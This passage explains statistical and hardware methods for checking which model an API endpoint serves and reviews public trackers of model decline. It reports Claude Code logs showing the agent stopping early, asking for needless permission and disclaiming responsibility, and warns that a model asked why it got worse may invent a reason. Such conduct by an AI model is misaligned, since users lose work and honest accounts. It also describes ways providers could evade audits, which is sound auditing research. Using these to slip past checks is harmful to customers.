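7. **Analyse the results once, at the planned end.** Count the questions that only the reference got right and those that only the service got right, and apply McNemar's test. Report the size of the drop with its 95% interval. A result of "no significant difference" with a margin of 3 points still allows a drop of 2.
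8. **Repeat a positive result.** Use new questions, or at least new answers from both sides. If nothing is wrong, two independent tests will both raise a false alarm only once in 400 times. If the second test also finds a drop, send the provider the request IDs and times as well as the scores, so that its engineers can look for a shared server or setting.
9. **Choose a method for continuous checks.** A team that wants to keep watching the service should switch to the betting test, or fix the number of future tests and correct for it.

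## How can an outsider test which model an API is serving?

An outsider can't inspect a provider's weights but can compare an endpoint's outputs with a trusted reference, such as outputs from the published weights or earlier outputs from the same endpoint. With a few hundred short requests, such tests usually detect a completely different model and often detect a 4-bit version of the right one. They often miss 8-bit versions of small models, and a provider that wanted to hide a substitution could defeat most of these tests.

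Simpler checks, such as asking a model to identify itself or comparing answers word for word, don't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked open-weight models to identify themselves. The models could name their family and developer but gave reliable answers about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt could also make one model claim another's name. Word-for-word comparison at a temperature of zero fails because of rounding differences. Over 100 requests, answers from several API services never exactly matched those from the same model on the researchers' own machine.

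### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a model, when asked for Australia's capital, answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20% of the time. After an update, it still answers Canberra 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are all Melbourne. Its accuracy is the same, so marking the answers right or wrong would never reveal the update, though reading them would almost certainly reveal it within 20 requests. Marking also doesn't work for the many requests that have no right answer, such as one for a birthday poem.

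The example also shows why a detected change doesn't prove lower quality, since Melbourne is no worse an answer than Sydney. A test that compares whole outputs can give as strong a signal for a bug fix, a better model or a harmless formatting change as for a damaged model.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the best-known test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference and the endpoint, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The standard version uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, each up to 50 tokens long.

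The *Hamming kernel* then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The cat ran off" match in two positions. Let A be the average number of matches between two reference answers, B the average between two of the endpoint's answers, and C the average between one answer from each side. The distance is

A + B − 2C.

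If both sides run the same model, answers from different sides match as often as answers from the same side, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose instead that each answer is one word, and the reference answers "red" and "blue" equally often while the endpoint answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Then A is 0.50, B is 0.82 and C is 0.50, so the distance is 0.32.

Chance alone produces some distance, so the tester needs a p-value. The tester can get one by pooling all the answers, shuffling them, splitting them into two new groups and calculating the distance again. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 3%.

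Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with known changes, such as quantization and *watermarking*, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. The test had more than 50% power to detect extra training after 42 small steps, even when that training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

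The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss a change in which words appear together. Suppose one model answers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and a broken one answers "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often. Each word is as common in its position for both models, so the distance is zero, though real faults rarely produce such an exact match.

### The Llama endpoints of 2024

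In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine providers ran for four Llama models. Providers commonly run models at 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost $1 or less.

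Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was. Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference's. An endpoint with the right weights could produce that pattern if it ignored the requested temperature, and the test detects a wrong temperature almost every time.

All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. A pass therefore doesn't show that an endpoint runs the original weights at full precision. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

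For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the results can be compared with accuracy on 20 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Flagged by the test | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 32-bit | – | 67% |
| Reference, 16-bit | – | 39% |
| Azure | No | 72% |
| Fireworks | Yes | 68% |
| Together AI | No | 66% |
| DeepInfra | No | 64% |
| Amazon | Yes | 52% |
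| Groq | Yes | 26% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 6% |

Three of the four flagged endpoints scored well below the 32-bit reference, and the fourth, from Fireworks, scored slightly above it. Across all pairs of versions, the distance between outputs explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). A large distance is therefore a good reason to check quality by hand, but it doesn't show the size or direction of any change in quality.

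The accuracy figures may be unreliable. Going from 32 bits to 16 normally barely affects accuracy, so a fall from 67% to 39% suggests that something else differed between the two reference runs. If so, the true link between distance and accuracy could be stronger or weaker than 0.392.

### Why Cai and colleagues found much lower power

Cai and colleagues tried the same test on smaller models quantized to 8 bits, with the original study's answer length, temperature and type of prompt. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false alarm rate.

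Much of the conflict disappears when the original results are broken down. The 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change and includes two models with 70 billion weights. For 8-bit quantization alone, Gao and colleagues' own figures range from 6% to 100%:

| Model | Power against 8-bit version | Power against 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
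| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 12% |

Cai and colleagues tested the hardest cases in this range, small models at 8 bits. The other paper's result for Llama 3 8B still doesn't match theirs, and neither paper explains the difference. Collecting more answers helps in such cases. In a harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt raised the test's power to detect an 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96%.

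These misses may not matter much to a customer, since 8-bit quantization usually has little effect on accuracy. They matter more to someone checking whether a provider serves the model it claims to serve.

Cai and colleagues also object that the distance can be large between two legitimate installations of the same model, because different serving software produces different outputs. They cite Together AI as a reputable provider with a large distance. The objection is sound in principle, since a test that detects any difference will also detect legitimate ones. But Together is a poor example, because its disclosed quantization could have contributed to the distance.

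### One request per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester must also run the published weights on a trusted machine to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

The test scores each answer by how predictable it is to the reference model. At each position in the answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If an answer's three tokens rank first, first and fourth, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.46. Less predictable answers score higher.

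If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.73. If the endpoint is serving the reference model, each position is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the positions over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A damaged model that outputs improbable tokens too often will have too many positions near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread.

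Zhu and colleagues compared this test with Model Equality Testing, allowing each 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. For 4-bit versions, the new test's average power was 39% for Gemma, 59% for Mistral and 64% for Llama, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for Model Equality Testing. For 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, no method did much better than chance. A hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to detect, with average power of at least 86%.

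On live endpoints, the two tests mostly agreed. Both clearly flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita, and neither reliably flagged Gemma at Nebius. They disagreed about Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which Model Equality Testing flagged every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. Its absence shifted every later character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found few matches. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

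### Watching a single token

Many customers only want to know whether an endpoint has changed since last week. They can use last week's outputs as the reference, so the method also works for closed models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and request the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new values, and the p-value again comes from shuffling.

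A token's probability contains far more information than a single chosen token. If the probability rises from 40% to 42%, a tester who sees probabilities can detect the change with one request, while a tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need thousands. Comparing token probabilities can detect a single step of extra training.

One study compared detection methods by making small changes to five open-weight models and calculating how often a changed model looked more different from the original than an unchanged one did. Chance would give 50%. Log probability tracking reached 92%, a question-by-question accuracy comparison on 100 algebra problems 88%, and Model Equality Testing, which compares whole outputs, 67%. Marking answers can therefore be more sensitive than comparing whole outputs, although the algebra test used much more text. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour for a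 year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. The method may also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as one that makes answers end sooner.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They used a very strict threshold, reporting a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

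The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software. In one case at the provider Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the researchers suspect a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

### Border inputs

A later method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first output token.

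Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 40%, and a small update raises the first to 40.2%. At a temperature of 1, a tester who counted tokens would need nearly a million requests before and after the update to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the software raises the probabilities to the power 1,000, which makes the first token about 147 times as likely as the second. The first token then appears almost every time instead of half the time, so a handful of requests will show the change. If one token had been well ahead before the update, the same change would have had no visible effect.

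To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce different first tokens. In theory, two tokens almost never tie exactly for most likely, but rounding creates ties, and variation between batches then makes the server choose differently on different requests. With 1,000 prompts, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints. The method fails if a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

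The tester records 50 answers to each border input as a reference and later collects three more. If all three are the same token, the tie may have broken. But three samples of an unbroken two-way tie will all be the same by chance with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%.

A single prompt is therefore useless as an alarm. Adding prompts makes matters worse if any one of them can trigger the alarm, since the chance of a false alarm with five is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Averaging the prompts' distances solves the problem, where a prompt's distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between its old and new token frequencies. For an even tie, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five such prompts can reach 0.5 only if each prompt gives three identical answers, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵).

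The researchers also counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Four chance alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely if the days were independent. But the days may not be independent, because a lasting shift in server load could break several ties the same way for days without any change to the model.

In early 2026, researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They estimate that hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. At that rate, all the checks in the study would have cost about seven cents.

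A public record confirms only one of the eight changes. Together AI's changelog shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. Many customers probably got better answers, though a program tuned to the old model could have broken. Because of its four-day rule, the study would have missed a fault as short as the 48-hour decline that OpenAI confirmed in Codex.

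If providers adopt serving software that gives repeatable outputs, border inputs will become harder to find, but testing would become even simpler. Any difference between outputs for the same prompt at a temperature of zero would show that something in the deployment had changed.

### Recognising a model by its favourite numbers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) showed that very short answers can help identify which model an API is serving. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and GPT-4o's answers varied among 42, 37, 57 and others.

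The study used ten such tasks, including random animals, favourite colours and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. It sent each of the 40 combinations of task and language to 165 models, usually 30 times. A model's answer frequencies across these combinations form its fingerprint. The census collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

To test the method, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and checked whether the halves matched each other better than they matched other models' answers. At the threshold where the method rejected genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 requests, both rates rose to 10.6%.

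An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The test would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 of the 950 that serve the right model, so 60% of the flagged endpoints would be flagged wrongly. A real audit would probably do worse, because the two halves came from the same mix of providers, and accuracy fell when the reference came from a different provider.

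Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. In ten pairs, the distance between the two fingerprints was larger than the smallest 5% of distances between different models. The paper overstates this result when it describes the ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are, because 95% of different-model pairs could be even further apart. The description does fit the most extreme pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, whose distance was 0.72, compared with a median of 0.46 for different models.

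The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. Their fingerprints were as close as those of two samples from one model usually are. This shows that the models behave similarly but doesn't prove that their weights are identical, and Writer could have started from Qwen and trained it further. Further training can also hide a model's origin. One Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 had a fingerprint closer to those of Qwen models than to that of any Llama model.

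The method leaves out models that always reason before answering, which is a serious limitation now that many leading models do.

### Auditing gateways

A *gateway* resells access to several companies' models through one interface. It adds another place where a request can go to the wrong model, lose part of its text or cost too much. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with GateScope, an auditing tool they built.

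GateScope checks the model's identity with questions from AIME and GPQA and questions about recent history and geography. It asks for a list of reasoning steps and a final answer in a fixed format, then records features such as the answer's correctness and the number and length of the steps. For each model, a classifier trained on answers from the developer's own endpoint tests whether the gateway's answers match. This uses more evidence than accuracy alone, but a gateway that adds its own system prompt could change the same features without changing the model.

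GateScope tests memory with a 25-turn conversation. It gives the model an identity and tells it one of the user's preferences, changes the subject, updates the preference, and changes the subject again. At the end, the model has to state its identity and the new preference. A failure can mean the gateway has silently deleted earlier messages or switched to a weaker model.

For billing, GateScope counts the tokens itself and calculates the expected price:

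(input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price.

*Cached* input is text the server has already processed, and many developers charge less for it. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At prices of $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens for new input, cached input and output, it should cost about 2.3 cents. A gateway that ignored the cache discount would charge 4.5 cents.

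GateScope also measures response times, but many things can slow a response, so Lin and colleagues treat delays only as supporting evidence.

The audit found undisclosed model substitutions, worse memory, charges that didn't match published prices, and large differences in how stable response times were. A customer who gets poor results through a gateway should therefore send the same requests directly to the developer before blaming the model.

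### Choosing a method

The yearly costs in the table are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the endpoint and a reference | Under $1 per audit in 2024; $146 a year | Different models, wrong temperature, most 4-bit versions | 8-bit versions of many small models; partial substitution |
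| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the endpoint; published weights on a trusted machine | 100 requests, plus 10,000 local answers | 4-bit versions, hidden system prompts, some partial substitution | 8-bit versions of small models; can't test closed models |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year | Very small changes over time | Changes that don't affect the first token |
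| Border inputs | First output token at the lowest temperature | About $2.20 a year | Small changes over time | Models with hidden reasoning; brief changes, under the four-day rule |
| Single-token fingerprinting | Short answers without reasoning; a trusted reference | A few cents or less for 240 requests | A different model or family | Close relatives of the claimed model |
| GateScope | Ordinary API access and billing records | Long answers and a 25-turn conversation | Wrong models, lost context, wrong charges | Causes inside the gateway |

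A customer could use a cheap method for continuous checks and run a larger accuracy test only after an alarm. The accuracy test is still necessary because comparing outputs cannot show that an endpoint has become worse at the customer's work.

### Providers that try to hide a change

A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. If the substitute answers a share q of them, every difference in token frequencies is multiplied by q. The distance in Model Equality Testing depends on the squares of those differences, so it is multiplied by q². At a 20% share, the distance is 4% of what it would be after a complete switch, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers. In simulations with 70-billion-weight Llama models, Cai and colleagues found that the test could detect a complete switch to an 8-bit version, but at a 20% share it flagged the substitution about as often as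 it raised false alarms.

Accidental mixtures are just as hard to detect. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, the distance would have been less than one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every request were affected.

A provider could also recognise test requests and send them to the genuine model. Public benchmark questions are easy to spot, and so are ten copies of one prompt or a single "x" sent every hour. The rank-based test is harder to spot because it sends ordinary user requests and doesn't repeat them, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider that knew the method. Bruckner suggests rewording the fingerprint questions for every audit but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprints still work after rewording.

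Providers can also withhold the information a test needs. Several have restricted API features that researchers had used to reconstruct models' full probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there more expensive, whether or not that was the aim.

These studies simulated deliberate evasion and did not find a provider doing it. Bruckner looked for one form of evasion, in which a provider replays stored answers instead of running the model. Such answers would be identical and almost instant. The census contained 2,040 sets of identical answers, and none came back fast enough to suggest replay.

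### Proof from the hardware

Some processors can prove what software they are running, a process called *attestation*. They have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. When this environment starts, the hardware computes a *hash* of the software, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software does, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published serving software. That software checks the hash of the weights before loading them, and encrypts the connection so that the provider can't secretly redirect requests.

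This would prevent the evasions that defeat statistical tests, because every request on the connection goes to the attested software. The slowdown seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection cut output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and added 11 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. With a single request, it cut output by 15%. They didn't test a large model spread over many GPUs. The purely mathematical alternative, a cryptographic proof of each answer, takes minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

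Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware, and serving software that outsiders can inspect. The customer also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. For a closed model, outsiders have no published weights to hash, so attestation can show only that the weights served under a model's name haven't changed.

Attestation also can't show that the software works properly. A server with the right weights but a faulty chat template would pass if the template was part of the provider's declared software. Attestation could rule out secret quantization as the cause of a gap, but a customer would still need to test the answers to learn whether the model performs as reported.

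## What have repeated tests of live services found?

Repeated tests have shown large changes in behaviour after a model update, but they have rarely caught the faults that providers later confirmed. Public trackers run too few tasks to detect a drop of two or three points within a week, and they don't use the products in the ways that triggered some of the worst bugs. Users noticed those bugs, but they have also complained when no fault was found.

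### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early test, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Because these were separate snapshots, the study measured the effect of an update, not a decline in one fixed model. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

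Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that a test containing only prime numbers can't distinguish a loss of ability from a change in the answer a model tends to give. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither checks whether the numbers are prime.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 then fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which is right half the time on a balanced test. (The paper puts the share at 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.)

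Even the 84% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. The composite numbers came from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites are even or end in 5. A model that spotted only those, and called everything else prime, would score

(100 + 67) / 2 = 83.5%.

Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found that the reasoning was mostly sound and seven of the conclusions were correct. Elsewhere, the model wrongly stated that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

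The model's behaviour did change, however. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually gave one word. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point drop came from the missing steps. A second task asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short range (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again skipped the steps.

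Critics made a similar point about the coding test, which required code to run exactly as the model returned it. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, so correct programs failed the test. The change hurt customers whose software ran the output directly, but it might not have affected those who removed the marks first.

Another project, *ChatLog* (2023), retested ChatGPT daily and monthly with questions from 21 benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks.

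### What daily testing costs

In 2025, Daily-Bench began daily runs of HELM Lite, a reduced collection of standard benchmarks, on five APIs, but Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because of the cost. A complete record of 40 daily tests on five services would contain 200 comparisons, about ten of which would be false alarms at a 5% false alarm rate.

Later public trackers save money by running fewer questions. eval-claude's *Did They Nerf Claude?* runs 50 GPQA-Diamond questions on Claude models twice a day through Claude Code, using an ordinary subscription. At 80% accuracy, each run has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The site has also removed 27 results from its history, six from longer runs with 200 questions and 21 from runs that hit a usage cap or partly failed. Removing these results is reasonable for tracking accuracy, but it also leaves out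 some of the days when a subscriber would have had the most trouble getting answers.

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* gives a model the same seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and grades the results mainly with the projects' own tests. This yields 294 attempts in a full day, which is good for detecting a change on those seven tasks but poorly suited to detecting changes elsewhere. The site also runs four long reasoning sessions a day and raises alarms separately for each group of tests, since a model can get worse at one kind of work but not another.

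### MarginLab's alarm in January 2026

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to model developers, runs Claude Code each day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. It has a similar tracker for Codex. It raises an alarm when the pass rate moves outside a 95% interval around a baseline. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds as 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400.

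In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. Programmers questioned the result in a Hacker News discussion copied at frontpage. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, thought that running 50 tasks once a day made the results too sensitive to chance. He would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many runs.

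Press's objection applies most strongly to the daily figures. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, its results are somewhat less noisy than they would be according to the ordinary formula.

Another commenter noticed a more serious problem, that the alarm seemed to treat the baseline as exact. If the baseline has as much random error as the new results, the threshold for 1,400 tasks rises from 2.3 points to about 3.3. A 4-point drop would still exceed that, but the graph went back only to January 8, so the tracker had about 1,100 results in total, fewer than the 1,400 this threshold assumes.

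Then Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness on January 26 and reversed the change on January 28. This is the closest a public tracker has come to a confirmed alarm, but the fault is unlikely to explain the whole drop. It could have affected at most three daily runs, so to lower a three-week average by 4 points, it would have had to cut accuracy on those days by about 28 points, twice the daily alarm threshold.

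The rest may have been chance or some other change. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the newest model. That matches what most customers run, but it means a drop in the score can come from a change to either Claude Code or the model. One commenter proposed testing the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 as well. If Anthropic were secretly substituting Sonnet on busy days, the Opus score should fall to Sonnet's level on those days and then recover, instead of drifting by a few points.

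The faults that Anthropic confirmed in 2026 show how much a tracker of this size can miss. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for 50 tasks a day at a pass rate near 50%, assuming the baseline is known exactly.

| Fault in Claude Code | Daily runs affected | Smallest drop the tracker could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Harness fault, January 26–28 | up to 3 | 8 points |
| Lower default effort, March 4 – April 7 | about 35 | 2.3 points, if it used the default |
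| Deleted reasoning, March 26 – April 10 | none, unless a session sat idle for an hour | – |
| Length limits, April 16–20 | up to 5 | 6 points |

Anthropic measured a 3% loss from the length limits on one evaluation, so the tracker would probably have missed it. The tracker was even less likely to detect the deletion bug, which affected idle sessions, though these are common in real use. Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account of the bug, had 11 Claude Code sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old, idle sessions than in new ones.

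### The BridgeBench claim

In April 2026, reports of a much larger drop circulated online. *Debugging Opus 4.6* (2026), a forum post that also promotes a model gateway, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3% on BridgeBench's test of whether models make things up when they analyse code. The model's rank fell from second to tenth within weeks.

The post describes the test as 30 tasks with 175 questions, but it doesn't say whether the earlier run used the same ones. If it did, the 15-point drop would be hard to dismiss as chance, because it would be more than twice the standard error of the difference. That standard error would be about 4.5 points if all the questions were independent, and perhaps 6 or 7 after allowing for related questions within a task. If the earlier run used fewer or easier tasks, the two scores can't be compared.

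The change in rank adds little evidence, because Opus 4.6 would no longer have been second even with its old score. GPT-5.4 is second in the later table, with 86.1%. Either the set of models compared or the test itself had changed between the two tables.

The post attributes the apparent decline to Claude Code's lower default effort and a new feature that lets the model decide how long to think. The first explanation works only if BridgeBench ran its tests through Claude Code, since the default didn't apply to the API. The post also cites a developer's test in which Opus 4.6 failed one prompt five times out of five while Opus 4.5 passed it every time. Without an earlier result for Opus 4.6 on that prompt, the test can't show a decline. The BridgeBench figures aren't yet evidence that Opus 4.6 got worse, but they are a reason to rerun the test with a fixed set of tasks.

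### Stella Laurenzo's logs

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group, assessed Claude Code using records of real work instead of a benchmark. Laurenzo's public report to Anthropic covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo concluded that Claude Code had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

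Claw Times, relaying The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Before March 8, a script had found no cases of Claude stopping early, asking for needless permission or disclaiming responsibility for a problem. It then found about ten a day until the end of the month. The report also estimated that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February.

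Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the 67% figure. Claude Code had started to hide the model's thinking from users, and hidden thinking doesn't appear in the locally saved logs, so an analysis of those logs could wrongly conclude that the thinking never happened. This is a good objection to the 67% figure, but it doesn't affect the counts of files read because they don't depend on visible thinking.

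Cherny also named two real changes: the lower default effort and, from February 9, the feature that lets Opus 4.6 decide how long to think. A user who claimed to be the report's author replied that the problems had continued at maximum effort with that feature turned off. The user blamed a hidden, demand-based limit on subscribers. Anthropic has not confirmed such a limit and has said it never lowers quality because of demand.

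Later that month, Anthropic announced the three faults in the product. InfoQ finds that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with them, but the dates fit only in part:

- The length limits began on April 16, after the report, so they can't have caused anything in it.
- The deletion bug began on March 26. It could explain forgetful behaviour in the last days of the month.
- The lower default effort began on March 4, just before the script's first hits, and could well explain why Claude read less. But if the sessions really ran at maximum effort, the default didn't apply to them, and none of the three faults explains the change between March 8 and March 25.

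None of the three can explain a decline in February either. Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had a problem, and Anthropic's account supports part of the diagnosis.

The method has weaknesses. The logs come from one working environment, which Laurenzo described as very consistent, but a real project still changes over several months. Fewer reads before an edit suggest careless work but don't measure how many edits were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the report from its own logs, according to a passage that a commenter quoted. A program can easily check the counts, but the explanation for them deserves more suspicion, because a model asked why it has got worse will probably give a reason even if it doesn't know the cause.

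Few other users could check the result against their own records. The self-described author noted that Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days by default. Users can make this kind of comparison only if they change that setting before problems begin.

### What user complaints are worth

Users have several times complained before a provider confirmed a fault. In August 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in a notice quoted by Willison that one of that summer's serving faults had affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That autumn, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex and reported several smaller faults rather than a single large one. These included slightly worse results from some older hardware and losses in long sessions that Codex had summarised repeatedly.

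In the clearest case, Fortune (2026) reported on April 14, 2026 that many developers and heavy users found Claude had become worse at following instructions and at complex work. Anthropic published its account of the three faults nine days later. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had previously implied first that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, and then that some changes were for users' benefit.

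The users were right about the decline, but the numbers cited to support their complaints were often weak evidence. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, and nobody else can check it without the tasks and the formula. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 51% and 50%, so this is evidence of a long-standing weakness rather than a recent decline.

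Similar complaints appear when there is no known fault, as they did after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the discussion of MarginLab's tracker, a developer of another product built on language models wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when no available statistic shows a decline. Several times, the developer had announced a fix before it reached the live product, and users immediately wrote in to praise the restored quality.

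An unchanged model can seem to decline because its users give it harder work. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. A new user who gives it 80% easy tasks will see it succeed

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%

of the time. A few months later the user trusts it more, and only 40% of the tasks are easy. The success rate is now 66%. The user may not notice the shift, because "fix this bug" feels like the same request even when the program has grown to several times its original size.

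Expectations also rise because people tend to remember a model's best early results and treat them as normal, so ordinary results later look like a decline. People who happen to get unusually good results in the first week are the most likely to be impressed, and their later results are usually worse.

How much a wave of complaints proves depends on how often such waves occur without a fault. Suppose a service has a serious fault in 20% of months, and that complaints surge in 90% of those months but also in 60% of the others. The probability of a fault in a month with a surge is then

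(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a surge can justify investigating and still be weak proof. If surges occurred in only 10% of healthy months, the probability would be 69%.

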